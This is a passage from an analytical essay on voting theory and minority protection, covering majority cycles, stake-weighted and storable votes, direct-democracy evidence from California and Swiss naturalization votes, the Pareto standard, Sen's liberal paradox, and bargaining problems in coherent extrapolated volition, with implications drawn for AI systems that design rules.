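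This requires that the burden of voting be unrelated to which side people support and how strongly they feel, and that it be close to zero for some people. If poor people find it harder to get time off work, their turnout will understate what they have at stake. People must also vote only to affect the result, not from duty or habit. The model implies that turnout approaches zero as the electorate grows. Turnout in national elections is far higher, so many real voters must have other reasons. The published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015), allows the size of the electorate to vary more widely and shows that the option with lower welfare can win when the model's conditions fail.

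In the Democratic AI training, every simulated player voted, so turnout couldn't show how much they cared. But the vote still partly reflected this, because the voting formula made players who gained only a little sometimes vote against their own interest. If the gains and losses in the 51 to 49 example are in the formula's units, each of the 51 winners supports the rule with a probability of 80 percent, and the losers almost never do. The rule gets about 41 votes out of 100 and loses. If all the gains and losses are ten times as large, the winners almost always support the rule, and it gets 51 votes. The expected vote share therefore reflects how much people care only when some of the stakes are small enough that people sometimes vote against their own interest.

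### Majorities that go in circles

With more than two options, majority voting may not settle on one. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat divide 100 coins by majority vote, and each wants as many coins as possible.

| Division | Ann | Ben | Cat | Who prefers it to the division above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 40 | 0 | |
| Second | 0 | 60 | 40 | Ben and Cat |
| Third | 40 | 0 | 60 | Ann and Cat |
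| First again | 60 | 40 | 0 | Ann and Ben |

When three people divide 100 coins by majority vote, any division can lose to another. Someone always has coins, and the other two can vote to split them between themselves. Even an equal division loses to one that gives two people 50 coins each. The Pareto and compensation criteria don't produce cycles here, but they don't help the group choose either. Every division is Pareto efficient, and the compensation test ranks them all equally because the total is always 100.

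Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) point out in *Democracy and Proportionality* that separate votes can also lead to a result that nobody wants. Suppose a group of three people votes on three projects, each of which would give a different member 3 units of utility and take 1 unit from each of the other two. Every project fails by 2 votes to 1. Yet all three people would prefer carrying out all the projects to doing nothing, because each would gain 3 units and lose only 2.

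Cycles can also occur when people rank answers from a language model. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, gives an example in which 55 percent of raters prefer the first answer to the second, 75 percent prefer the second to the third, and 70 percent prefer the third to the first. Mishra uses the example to show that different voting rules choose different winners. Mishra also says that majority rule chooses the second answer, but each answer loses to another by majority vote. The paper's broader point rests on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always give a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two options without regard to the others, unless it follows one person's ranking.

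Some questions don't produce cycles. If the options lie along a line, such as the size of a monthly service charge, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own favorite, the median person's favorite can't lose a majority vote to any other amount. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, show that majority rule satisfies five standard conditions over a wider range of possible preferences than essentially any other voting rule. However, majority rule does badly when the problem is dividing a fixed sum of money.

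Suppose an optimizer is scored by the number of votes its rule wins against a rival rule, and the rival divides 100 coins equally among three people. The optimizer can win by taking coins from one person and giving them to the other two. If the researchers then make the winning rule the new rival and train again, training may cycle through different divisions of the same coins. Each rule could win two thirds of the vote against the one before it, so the score would stay high even though the group never had more than 100 coins.

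The smooth voting formula from Democratic AI still has this problem. If each coin counts as one unit in the formula, taking 2 coins from one person and giving 1 to each of the other two always wins an expected 1.66 votes out of 3.

Koster and colleagues' game had some protection because one rule beat all the others in their simulated tournament, the network treated all seats alike, and taking too much from a player could shrink the fund. A system that divides a fixed budget among identifiable groups would have none of these safeguards. Its designers could at least test each new rule against all the earlier ones, which would reveal a cycle that a test against only the most recent one would miss.

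### Reforms that people like only afterwards

A vote also depends on what people know when they cast it. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform, and 40 of them know that they will gain 1 coin each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 coin and 40 will lose 1, but none of the 60 knows which group they will be in. Each of them expects to gain

(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

of a coin, so all 60 vote against the reform and it fails by 60 to 40. If the group had adopted it anyway, 60 people would have gained and 40 would have lost, so it would have survived a second vote by 60 to 40. It also passes the compensation test, because the winners could repay the 40 coins that the losers lost and still have 20 left.

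The example restates one from *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991). Nobody in it is irrational or afraid of risk, and everyone knows how many people will win and lose. Fernandez and Rodrik suggest that the example could explain the history of trade reform in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the new policy's strongest defender.

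Uncertainty can also help a bad reform to pass. In another of their examples, scaled to 100 voters, 10 people know they will gain. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each, but nobody knows which of them will gain. Each of the 90 expects a small gain, so everyone votes for the reform. Once it passes, the 70 losers find out that they have lost and can vote to repeal it. When voters reject a good reform, nobody learns who would have gained from it, so they have no new reason to reconsider. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this kind of uncertainty favors the status quo.

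Ciccone (2004), in a comment on *Resistance to Reform*, shows that voters may keep a policy they would have rejected had they known their own costs from the start, because people adapt to a reform once it is in place, for instance by moving to the industry that benefits. Ciccone also notes that if all voters are equally uncertain, they pass exactly those reforms that produce a net gain. In the example with 100 people, each would then expect to gain 0.2 coins, and all would vote for the reform. It fails because 40 people already know they will win, which leaves the others with worse odds.

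Equal uncertainty would also solve the problem of intensity. If nobody knew whether they would be among the 51 people who gain 1 or the 49 who lose 10, everyone would expect to lose 4.39 and vote no. Each voter would average the gains and losses of the whole group, as a utilitarian does. Real voters usually know something about their own position, and in Democratic AI they knew a lot because they had played under both rules before voting. That made them less likely to reject a rule they would have liked, but it also let them vote for their own interests at others' expense.

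### Equal votes, or votes in proportion to stakes

Rae's argument assumed that members form their opinions independently. In a footnote, he considered what happens if three members of a committee of five first settle each question among themselves by majority and then vote together. Each of the three gets her way 75 percent of the time instead of 69. The other two lose all influence and get their way only half the time, by chance. The average for the committee falls to 65 percent.

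A persistent minority, meaning a group that loses most votes on the questions it cares about, can do far worse than that. Suppose the same 60 people outvote the same 40 on every question. On average, people get their way 60 percent of the time, as they would if a different 40 people lost each time. Rae's measure and the vote counts are the same in both cases.

Philosophers disagree about whether equal votes are enough to make this fair. According to Thomas Christiano, majority rule isn't an unequal procedure just because some people get what they want and others do not. It is anonymous and neutral, so the 40 would have won if they had been the 60. He argues that people have interests in matters that a group can settle only collectively, and that giving those interests equal consideration requires giving people equal power.

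Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal power gives people equal consideration only when their stakes are roughly equal. They propose instead that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." By stakes they mean how much the choice affects a person's life, not how strongly the person feels or how much money is involved. They accept equal votes in national elections, where they think citizens' stakes are comparable. But they think a town's residents should have most of the power over decisions about the town, and each person should have sole power over what he or she may think. They see individual rights as an application of this principle, while others see them as a limit on democracy.

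They also prove a result about weighted votes. Let *I*(*x*) be how well a person's life goes under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that may give extra importance to people who are badly off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, each person's vote has a weight equal to the size of the difference

*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))

ignoring its sign. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winner is the option with the higher sum of *f*(*I*) over all voters. The winning side has more weight exactly when its gains, measured by *f*, exceed the other side's losses. If *f* simply leaves *I* unchanged, this is utilitarian welfare, and the rule in the earlier example loses by 490 to 51.

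Weighted votes can't go in circles, because they rank options by a single numerical score. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are dividing 100 coins, and *f* is the square root of each person's coins. In a vote between an equal division and one that gives Ann 60, Ben 40 and Cat 0, Ann and Ben vote for the unequal division with a combined weight of 2.5. Cat votes against it with a weight of 5.8 and wins, although she is outnumbered.

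One objection is that anyone who could measure the stakes this precisely would already know the best option and wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that stakes show how much a decision matters to people but not which side they are on. This answer is convincing for rough weights. For example, a council may know that a new road matters most to the people living beside it without knowing whether they want it. The answer is less convincing for the exact weights in the theorem, which would be hard to calculate without knowing how well each person would do under both options. In small groups, weights are also a poor guide to voting power. A person with one vote facing three people with two votes each can never affect the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore offer their principle as a guideline, not an exact formula. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also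 want to weight votes but reject this method and propose a criterion based on personal autonomy.

Stake-weighted votes may not help a persistent minority at all. If each question matters equally to everyone, weighting votes in proportion to stakes still lets the 60 outvote the 40 every time. The 40 can win some votes if *f* gives priority to people who are worse off and the weights take earlier defeats into account. Suppose everyone starts with 10 units of well-being, each victory adds 1 unit for every person on the winning side, and *f* is the logarithm. The majority then wins the first six votes. By the seventh, its members have 16 units each and the others still have 10, so an extra unit for each of the 40 counts for enough more that they win despite being fewer.

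Somebody also has to set the weights, which requires the comparisons between people that an equal vote avoids. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose collective control of AI development in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They think different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and that the weights should themselves be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advice. But the council would need its own voting rule, and a minority that expects to lose every vote has no more reason to trust the majority to set the weights than to make the decision itself.

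## How outvoted minorities fare

Researchers can check whether minorities lose most of the votes they care about, at least in places that hold many popular votes. They need to find out how often a minority loses, how much its losses harm it, and whether another procedure would have treated it better. A group may rarely lose but suffer serious harm when it does. It may also lose often and still have nothing to gain from a different procedure, if elected politicians would have made the same decisions.

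### Civil rights on the ballot

In about half of the US states, citizens can propose a law by collecting signatures and then pass it by majority vote without the legislature. *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote* (Gamble, 1997) examined more than three decades of popular votes in five areas: housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policies. Voters approved over three quarters of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

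Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler criticized Gamble's sample in a chapter of *Citizens as Legislators* (Bowler, Donovan and Tolbert, 1998). Most of the cases were local votes that had attracted journalists or academics, and a vote that harms a minority is presumably more likely to attract them than one that doesn't. Donovan and Bowler also expected local votes to be worse for minorities than statewide ones. They based this on James Madison's argument in the *Federalist Papers* that a large territory contains so many different interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone. A small town or an apartment block has fewer such divisions.

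They therefore listed every statewide measure on gay rights and AIDS from 1978 to 1995. Only three of the 11 passed, or 27 percent, while voters approved 38 percent of all state initiatives between 1898 and 1992. One of the three applied to violent criminals and not to people with AIDS in general, and courts overturned the other two.

Minorities did best on gay rights and AIDS, so this result makes statewide voters look more tolerant than they were overall. Donovan and Bowler also list the statewide measures in all five of Gamble's areas. The table sorts that list by area to show how much outcomes depend on the topic. It adds Colorado's Amendment 2 of 1992, an anti-gay measure that they count among the 11 but leave off the longer list.

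| Area | Statewide measures, 1960–1995 | Passed and restricted minority rights |
|---|---|---|
| School desegregation | 5 | 4 |
| English-language laws | 5 | 4 |
| Housing and public accommodations | 5 | 2 |
| Gay rights | 7 | 2 |
| AIDS policies | 4 | 0 |
| All areas | 26 | 12 |

The overall pass rate is 46 percent, though Donovan and Bowler put it at 50 percent in their text. Both figures are far below Gamble's but above the usual pass rate for initiatives. With only 26 measures, a few close results could have changed the rate considerably.

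Later votes gave less support to the theory that large electorates protect minorities. In 2004, thirteen states voted on constitutional bans on same-sex marriage, and all thirteen bans passed. But the legislatures in most of these states had already enacted a ban. Donovan and Bowler point out that state legislatures were rushing to ban the recognition of same-sex marriages in 1996, when no state allowed them, and that none of those early bans came from a popular vote.

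A high pass rate doesn't show that popular votes are worse for minorities than legislatures are. *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2019) lists a 2007 study by Donald Haider-Markel and colleagues among those that found direct democracy biased against minorities. But it also quotes John Matsusaka's reminder that legislatures passed almost all of the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the South. Pass rates also depend on what reaches the ballot, since collecting signatures is expensive and sponsors have little reason to pay for measures they expect voters to reject.

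### How often minority voters win in California

In *Minorities and Direct Legislation* (2002), Hajnal, Gerber and Louch asked how often minority voters end up on the winning side of ballot measures in general, including those on taxes, bonds and the environment. They used 17 *Los Angeles Times* exit polls of Californians from 1978 to 2000, covering 51 propositions. White people made up about half of the state's population by the end of this period but 68 percent of its voters. White voters could have decided every proposition if they had all voted the same way.

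After adjusting for income, education, party and other characteristics, Hajnal and colleagues found that a white voter had a 62 percent chance of being on the winning side, while Black, Latino and Asian American voters each had a 59 or 60 percent chance. Without the adjustments, the figures are 61 percent for white voters and 56 percent for each of the other groups, a gap of 5 points, which is still small. The unadjusted figures better describe how often minorities lose, because a Latino voter who loses for being poorer or more liberal than average has still lost.

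Part of the reason is that the groups mostly wanted the same things. On average, white voters' support for a proposition differed from Black voters' by 13 points, from Latinos' by 10 and from Asian Americans' by 9. Liberals and conservatives differed by 26 points. White voters were also divided, with only 61 percent of them voting the same way on the average proposition. This is closer to the world Rae assumed, in which people have different allies on different questions and everyone wins some of the time.

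Hajnal and colleagues then looked at propositions on the five issues that minority voters ranked most important: education, crime, the economy, immigration and poverty. Black and Asian American voters won about as often as white voters, while Latinos won 52 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for white voters. Latinos did better when at least 60 percent of them agreed on a proposition, but they still won slightly less often than white voters.

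Eight of the 128 propositions since 1970 directly targeted racial or ethnic minorities. Hajnal and colleagues had data on six of these, all of which passed. The six concerned school busing, English-only ballots, English as the official language, services for illegal immigrants, affirmative action and bilingual education.

| Percentage on the winning side | White | Black | Latino | Asian American |
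|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 propositions, adjusted | 62 | 60 | 59 | 60 |
| Issues minorities rank highest, adjusted | 59 | 59 | 52 | 59 |
| Targeted propositions, adjusted | 71 | 64 | 40 | 56 |
| Targeted propositions, average share in polls | 66 | 44 | 36 | 47 |

The last two rows give quite different impressions. The adjusted figures describe a hypothetical middle-income man from California's Central Valley with moderate views and no attachment to either main party. Hajnal and colleagues conclude from them that a Black voter is more likely than not to win even when a measure targets minorities. But actual Black voters differ from this hypothetical man in their politics, and the majority of them was on the winning side for only one of the six propositions, the one that made English the official language. The last row averages each group's support for the six measures (four for Asian Americans,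 because the older polls included too few of them). By that count, Latinos, Black voters and Asian Americans all lost more often than they won.

None of these groups voted as a bloc, however. Among Latinos, 37 percent supported even the measure against bilingual education. Minority voters also did not turn against the system as a whole. In 1997, 57 percent of Black voters called ballot propositions a good thing for California, and only 9 percent a bad thing.

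### How much a loss costs

Counting wins gives a bond for new parks the same weight as a ban on public services for illegal immigrants. If Latinos win 56 percent of the 120 ordinary propositions and 36 percent of the 8 targeted ones, they have about 14 more wins than losses on the ordinary propositions and about 2 more losses than wins on the targeted ones. They lose overall if a targeted proposition matters to them more than six or seven times as much as an ordinary one. Nobody has measured that ratio, but six or seven doesn't seem high when a targeted proposition can decide whether a child may go to school or see a doctor.

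Hajnal and colleagues warn that focusing on the few measures that target minorities gives a skewed view of direct democracy. They are right about the average vote, but their point is less reassuring about minority rights, because a single vote can take those rights away.

Reviewers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government concludes that most of the evidence does not support the fear that direct democracy will undermine minority rights. Dyck and Lascher found 15 California initiatives from 1946 to 2016 that aimed to restrict the rights of racial, ethnic, sexual or other minorities, and only one that aimed to expand civil rights. Both can be right if most initiatives have little to do with minorities and nearly all the rest seek to restrict their rights. The California pattern may not hold everywhere, since the Movement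 Advancement Project (2025), an advocacy group, notes that US initiatives have often expanded rights as well as restricted them.

Vatter and Danaci (2010), in *Majority tyranny due to popular votes?*, find that popular votes neither reliably protect minorities nor reliably harm them. The effect depends largely on how well a minority is integrated and whether the majority regards it as an out-group. That would fit the California results, where Latinos did worst. Hajnal and colleagues speculate that white voters felt more threatened by the large and growing Latino population than by the smaller, stable Black one.

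Some of the harm may come from the campaign itself. In a summary of their research for the LSE (2013), Donovan and Tolbert argue that a public campaign against a group can turn people against it even if the measure fails or a court strikes it down. In the same-sex marriage votes of 2004, they expected the effect to be strongest among frequent churchgoers, who were more likely to hear negative information about gays and lesbians and to accept it. They add that US courts rarely consider how the voting process affects a minority.

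The California record probably understates the danger of an optimizer that maximizes votes. White Californians could have outvoted everyone else, but most propositions gave them no reason to unite. Sponsors wrote those propositions for many purposes, whereas an optimizer would favor any rule that united the majority at a minority's expense. A good average could also hide serious harm. If a system designed a hundred rules that pleased every group and eight that badly hurt one of them, that group's average vote share would still look good. Designers would need to separately check the rules that are worst for each group.

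### Citizenship votes in Switzerland

To find out whether another procedure would have treated a minority better, researchers need to compare the same kind of decision made under both procedures. Swiss courts unintentionally made such a comparison possible. Immigrants apply for Swiss citizenship in the town where they live, and in the 1990s almost four fifths of towns let their citizens vote on each applicant. Most of these towns voted by a show of hands at an assembly, but a few sent out leaflets describing the applicants and held a secret ballot.

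In 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship applications were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants can appeal, so they must be given a reason, and a secret ballot doesn't provide one. A 2004 ruling created the same problem for assemblies, which had been using whatever complaints people raised at the meeting as the official reason. About 600 towns eventually had to hand these decisions to their elected councils.

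Hainmueller and Hangartner followed about 1,400 towns from 1991 to 2009. They calculated the percentage of eligible foreign residents who became citizens each year through the ordinary process. They then compared each town's rate before and after the switch, removing any change that affected all towns in the same year.

Under popular votes, an average of 2 percent of eligible residents became citizens each year. The switch to councils raised the rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60 percent (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 79 percent). Hainmueller and Hangartner estimate that without the switch, about 12,000 fewer people would have become citizens over five years.

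Better applicants can't explain the jump. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so people whose cases came up just after the switch had applied without knowing it was coming. A general change in attitudes toward immigrants is also unlikely to explain it. The towns that switched showed no unusual trend in the five years before, and there was no change for immigrants married to Swiss citizens, whose applications went to a federal office instead of the town.

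The benefit went mainly to the applicants voters had treated worst, those from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia. Applicants from southern Europe gained little or nothing. In an earlier study of the leaflets and secret ballots, *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) had found that an applicant's country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic, including language skills. According to a summary by the same researchers, voters were over ten times more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than applicants from countries such as Italy. The switch also made a large difference in towns where the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party was strong, and almost none where it had little support.

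### Why councils approved more applicants

The councils also decided by majority vote, and the same voters elected them, so majority voting alone can't explain the harm to the applicants.

Hainmueller and Hangartner consider four explanations. They doubt the first, that councils worked faster, because clearing a backlog would have caused only a temporary jump, whereas the effect more than doubled the original rate within three years. They also doubt that councils knew more about the applicants, since voters had received detailed leaflets or, in many assemblies, questioned applicants in person.

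A third possibility is that politicians are more tolerant than voters. There is no good data on what local politicians privately thought, so Hainmueller and Hangartner argue indirectly. The Swiss People's Party had more council seats where it had more voters, which suggests that councils shared the views of their towns. And if politicians were somewhat more tolerant everywhere, the gains should have been similar for all groups and all towns. Instead, they were concentrated where hostility was greatest.

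The remaining explanation, which they favor, is that councils had to answer to the law. Swiss law allows a town to reject someone for poor language skills but not for being Turkish. Voters could ignore this without consequence, but a council had to publish its reasons and might have to defend them in court. Of the 37 town secretaries who discussed why the rate had risen, 25 said that the duty to justify a rejection played a major role. One said that legislators "cannot afford to decide based on emotions like the voters."

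Hainmueller and Hangartner also looked at what happened after rejected applicants won appeals. Where councils decided, naturalization rates were about 40 percent higher in the year after a high rate of successful appeals. They found no effect where citizens still voted, but that result rests on only 79 observations from 35 towns, too few to exclude an effect as large as the one for councils. The evidence that switching to councils helped immigrants is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it helped.

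If the explanation is right, it matters for AI-designed rules. The network in Democratic AI gave no reasons for how it divided the fund, much like Swiss voters in a secret ballot. Adding a human council that approves the result by majority vote might change little unless the council also had to justify what the rule did to each group, and someone outside could overrule it. Some grounds for treating people differently could be ruled out from the start, as Swiss law rules out national origin. Unless an optimizer's objective penalized rules that people successfully appealed against, appeals would not influence its training, and the next version could make the same mistake.

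The Swiss applicants also had no vote, unlike every player in the fund game. A system that maximizes the approval of current citizens would give weight to applicants only as far as those citizens care about them.

### Who gets left out of a bargain

Another way to treat a minority better is to make its agreement necessary. Suppose three people want to divide 100 coins, and each wants as many as possible. They draw lots to choose who proposes a division. If the proposal fails, a tenth of the coins disappear and they draw lots again.

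If the first proposal fails, 90 coins remain and all three people have the same prospects. Each can then expect 30 coins on average, so each will accept 30 now. Under majority rule, the first proposer needs only one other vote, so she offers 30 coins to one person, keeps 70 and leaves the third with nothing. Under unanimity, she has to offer 30 to each of the others and keeps 40.

Before drawing lots, each person expects 33.3 coins under either rule, but majority rule gives everyone a one in three chance of getting nothing. Someone who cares only about the average would be indifferent between the rules, while anyone who dislikes that risk would choose unanimity.

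Now suppose that two of the three are friends and always choose each other as partners. Under majority rule, the third person becomes a persistent minority. She receives coins only when she is the proposer, and her expected share falls to about 22. She would accept about 19 coins for her vote, while each friend would demand about 35 from the other. A friend who proposes therefore gives up about 16 coins by excluding her, whereas a purely selfish proposer would choose her as a partner.

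This protection disappears when an optimizer makes all the proposals. The third person's 22 coins come entirely from her own turns as proposer, and those turns are also why the friends have to pay each other so much. If someone else always writes the proposal and needs only the votes of the two friends, she has nothing the others need.

The calculation predicts that people will agree immediately under both rules, which is optimistic. Under unanimity, a person who insists on 50 coins can hold up everyone, and the group loses a tenth of the remaining coins with each delay. Under majority rule, the others can leave her out and go ahead.

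### Saving votes for what matters most

A minority without a veto can also win sometimes if its members can concentrate their votes. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, a system in which each person receives a stock of votes to spread over a series of decisions. Someone who cares little about one question can save a vote for another.

Suppose a group of five makes two decisions, and three members always disagree with the other two. Winning the first decision is worth 1 unit of utility to each majority member and 5 to each minority member. Winning the second is worth 5 to each majority member and 1 to each minority member. The losing side gets nothing.

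With ordinary votes, the majority wins both decisions, for a total of 18 units, and the minority gets nothing. With storable votes, each person has two votes to use as they like. If the two minority members put all four of their votes on the first decision, and each majority member uses one vote on each, the minority wins the first decision by 4 to 3. The majority wins the second by 3 to 0. The minority now gets 10 units, the majority gets 15, and the total rises to 25.

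The earlier proposal to weight votes by stakes requires someone to set the weights, whereas this system lets voters set their own. They have a reason not to exaggerate, because a vote they use on one question is unavailable for the next. The system also doesn't need to identify the minority in advance. It would work the same way if the 60 people who always outvote the other 40 had never thought of themselves as a group.

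If the majority guesses what the minority will do, however, it can put five of its six votes on the first decision and one on the second, and win both. But two minority votes would then beat it on the second decision, which it cares about most. With six votes against four, no fixed plan guarantees that the majority wins both decisions, so the minority can expect to win sometimes if it votes unpredictably.

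The total can also fall. If winning the first decision is worth 5 units to everyone and winning the second is worth 1, a majority that wins both gets 18 units. If the minority uses its four votes to win the first and the majority wins the second, the total drops to 13. Storable votes raise the total only when the minority tends to win the decisions that matter more to it than to the majority. Whether the loss in other cases is acceptable depends on how much the group values the minority winning at all.

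An AI system that designs many rules for the same group could use such votes, letting members decide how many to spend on each rule. This wouldn't work for a single tax schedule, because members would have nothing to save votes for. The system would also have to present its rules in an order and form not chosen to help them pass. If it could combine a rule that hurts the minority with one the minority badly needs, saved votes would be of little use. Saved votes also wouldn't have helped the Swiss applicants, who had no votes to save.

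## Pareto improvement as a target: consent, vetoes and the choice of baseline

The Pareto standard protects everyone a rule affects, including people who have no vote. If an AI system may make only Pareto improvements, no majority can use it to make anyone else worse off. Nobody then has grounds to object on their own behalf, though some may resent that others gained more. Econlib, an online economics library, notes that the standard also survived Robbins's critique because it doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's.

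Requiring Pareto improvements would have done little for the Swiss citizenship applicants, however. Rejecting an applicant leaves her no worse off than before, while approving her makes someone worse off if even one citizen dislikes having her as a compatriot.

"Worse off" is also ambiguous. Economists usually ask whether a person would prefer the old situation, but people sometimes prefer what is bad for them. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) gives the example of a smoker who prefers to keep smoking, and warns that a change everybody prefers may not increase anybody's welfare. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it draws a conclusion about the general good from what people prefer.

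### Most changes have a loser

The Pareto standard can't rank the relative and proportional rules in the common-fund game, because a switch in either direction hurts someone.

In a large group, a reform will normally make at least one person worse off. Suppose a reform has a 99 percent chance of leaving any given person no worse off, independently of everyone else. The chance that it makes nobody worse off is 37 percent in a group of 100 and about 1 in 23,000 in a group of 1,000.

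When a new rule would help some people and hurt others, the Pareto criterion doesn't rank it above or below the old one. But a system that may make only Pareto improvements will keep the old rule whenever it finds someone who would lose from the change, so in practice it favors the status quo. Hicks feared that so much caution "might easily become an excuse for the shirking of live issues" (quoted in Interfluidity).

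A designer can find more Pareto improvements by combining changes. In the earlier example of three projects, every project has losers on its own, but all three together leave each person 3 − 2 = 1 unit better off.

People can also consent before they know who will lose. If each of ten people has a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 coin and a 10 percent chance of losing 5, each expects to gain 0.4 coins and may well agree. The person who later loses 5 coins did accept the gamble, but she is still worse off and would now like to cancel the deal. Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity would also let more changes through, but some people could then lose without having agreed to the change.

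### Who gets the veto

Anyone who prefers the baseline to a proposed change can block it. Whoever sets the baseline therefore decides who has a veto.

Suppose a family owns the only well in a village and charges the other households for water. If the baseline is the current arrangement, the family can veto halving the price, because that would hurt it. If the baseline is a shared well with free water, any household can veto the charge for the same reason. The Pareto standard doesn't determine which baseline is right, because the dispute is about who was entitled to the well.

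Requiring Pareto improvements protects an unjust starting point as much as a just one. Freeing an enslaved person is not a Pareto improvement unless someone compensates the owner. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

There are still reasons to start from the status quo. People plan their lives around existing rules, and a designer who could pick any baseline could pick one at which the intended victim already has nothing. That risk is a good reason not to let the designer choose the baseline alone, but it doesn't make the existing distribution fair.

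People who can make the baseline worse also gain bargaining power. If the family can credibly threaten to block the well, and "no water" becomes the baseline, even a price of 15 coins may look like an improvement to every household.

### Which improvement to choose

Suppose 16 coins arrive every round and four players get 4 coins each. If the supply then grows to 20, giving everyone 5 coins is a Pareto improvement. So is leaving one player with 4 and giving each of the others 5.33.

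The Pareto standard doesn't rank these divisions, so the choice between them depends on something else. If the designer maximizes votes, or if three players control the choice, the fourth may get none of the growth. The standard only ensures that she doesn't lose what she had. The order of decisions also matters, because once the group has adopted the unequal division and treats it as the baseline, moving to 5 coins each would hurt three players, and any of them could veto it.

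### Preferences about other people's lives

In the coin examples, people care only about what they receive. Real people also have preferences about how others live, and the Pareto standard counts these too. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, holds that some choices should belong to the individual, such as whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of the community cares which you choose. He shows that even a very weak requirement of this kind can conflict with the Pareto standard.

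The example involves two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their preferences as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

If Lewd and Prude each have the sole right to decide whether they themselves read the book, then "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it". But both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it" by the Pareto standard, and each of the three outcomes loses to another.

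In the example of Lewd and Prude, the Pareto standard alone rules out only Lewd reading the book, which is what happens if each decides for himself. It permits either Prude reading the book or nobody reading it, and Prude would most like nobody to read it. An account quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) is therefore not quite right to say that the Pareto principle requires Prude to read the book because this is the pair's joint first preference.

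One answer is that Lewd and Prude could make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone. If both agree freely, they are using their liberty. But Prude would still be tempted to leave the book unread, so someone would have to check on him. Letting them make the deal also differs from having an AI system impose the same outcome because it has worked out that both would prefer it.

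*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes Sen's liberal paradox as a conflict between liberty, the Pareto principle and accepting any preferences people might have. A standard way out is to restrict the preferences, for example by assuming that Lewd and Prude each care only about what they themselves read, but a designer can't count on people having such preferences.

### Bargaining with someone who wants to hurt others

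Hostile preferences cause worse problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that an extremely advanced AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that they would agree. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In one version, delegates for each person bargain over what the AI will do, assuming that if they fail to agree, a randomly selected delegate will decide everything.

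Thomas Cederborg pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this baseline gives power to anyone who wants to hurt others. To avoid a small chance of the worst punishment imaginable, people will agree to a milder punishment that is certain. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. In the note's example, 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If every other delegate would choose heaven for all, an ordinary person's expected utility from the random choice is

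0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Getting nothing is worth 0, which is slightly better, so the 1 percent can demand the entire future in return for not creating hell.

A commenter on a later post by Cederborg, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), offered a smaller example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each. One button can make 20 more cakes, and another tortures heretics. A heretic's utility is the number of cakes she gets minus the amount of torture she suffers. The fanatic's is his own cakes, plus the heretics' torture, minus the cakes that go to heretics. Giving everyone 2 new cakes would change the fanatic's utility by 2 − 18 = −16, so he would veto it. The commenter would instead give him 11 and each heretic 1. Each heretic then gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. This is a Pareto improvement, though the commenter admits it isn't especially fair.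 The fanatic gets nine more cakes than under the equal division, which he could not have vetoed if he didn't mind heretics eating cake.

The result is much worse with a random baseline. Suppose that if the ten don't agree, they draw lots. If the fanatic wins, he inflicts 100 units of torture on each heretic, and if a heretic wins, nobody presses either button. Each heretic's expected utility is −10, and the fanatic's is 0.1 × 900 = 90. The AI proposes to inflict 9 units of torture on each heretic for certain and give the fanatic all 20 cakes. The heretics get −9 instead of −10, and the fanatic gets 81 + 20 = 101 instead of 90. Everyone prefers this to drawing lots, yet the heretics would have been far better off if nobody had built the AI.

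An obvious repair is to use a world without the AI as the baseline and allow only Pareto improvements on it. This rules out torturing the heretics, but Cederborg argues that it also rules out every other action, because in a group of billions any action will make someone worse off. In the discussion of the post, Cederborg imagines Bob, who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. Unlike the fanatic in the cake example, Bob can't be compensated for giving up the punishment. Dave is a heretic who objects to being punished, so together they veto every possible AI.

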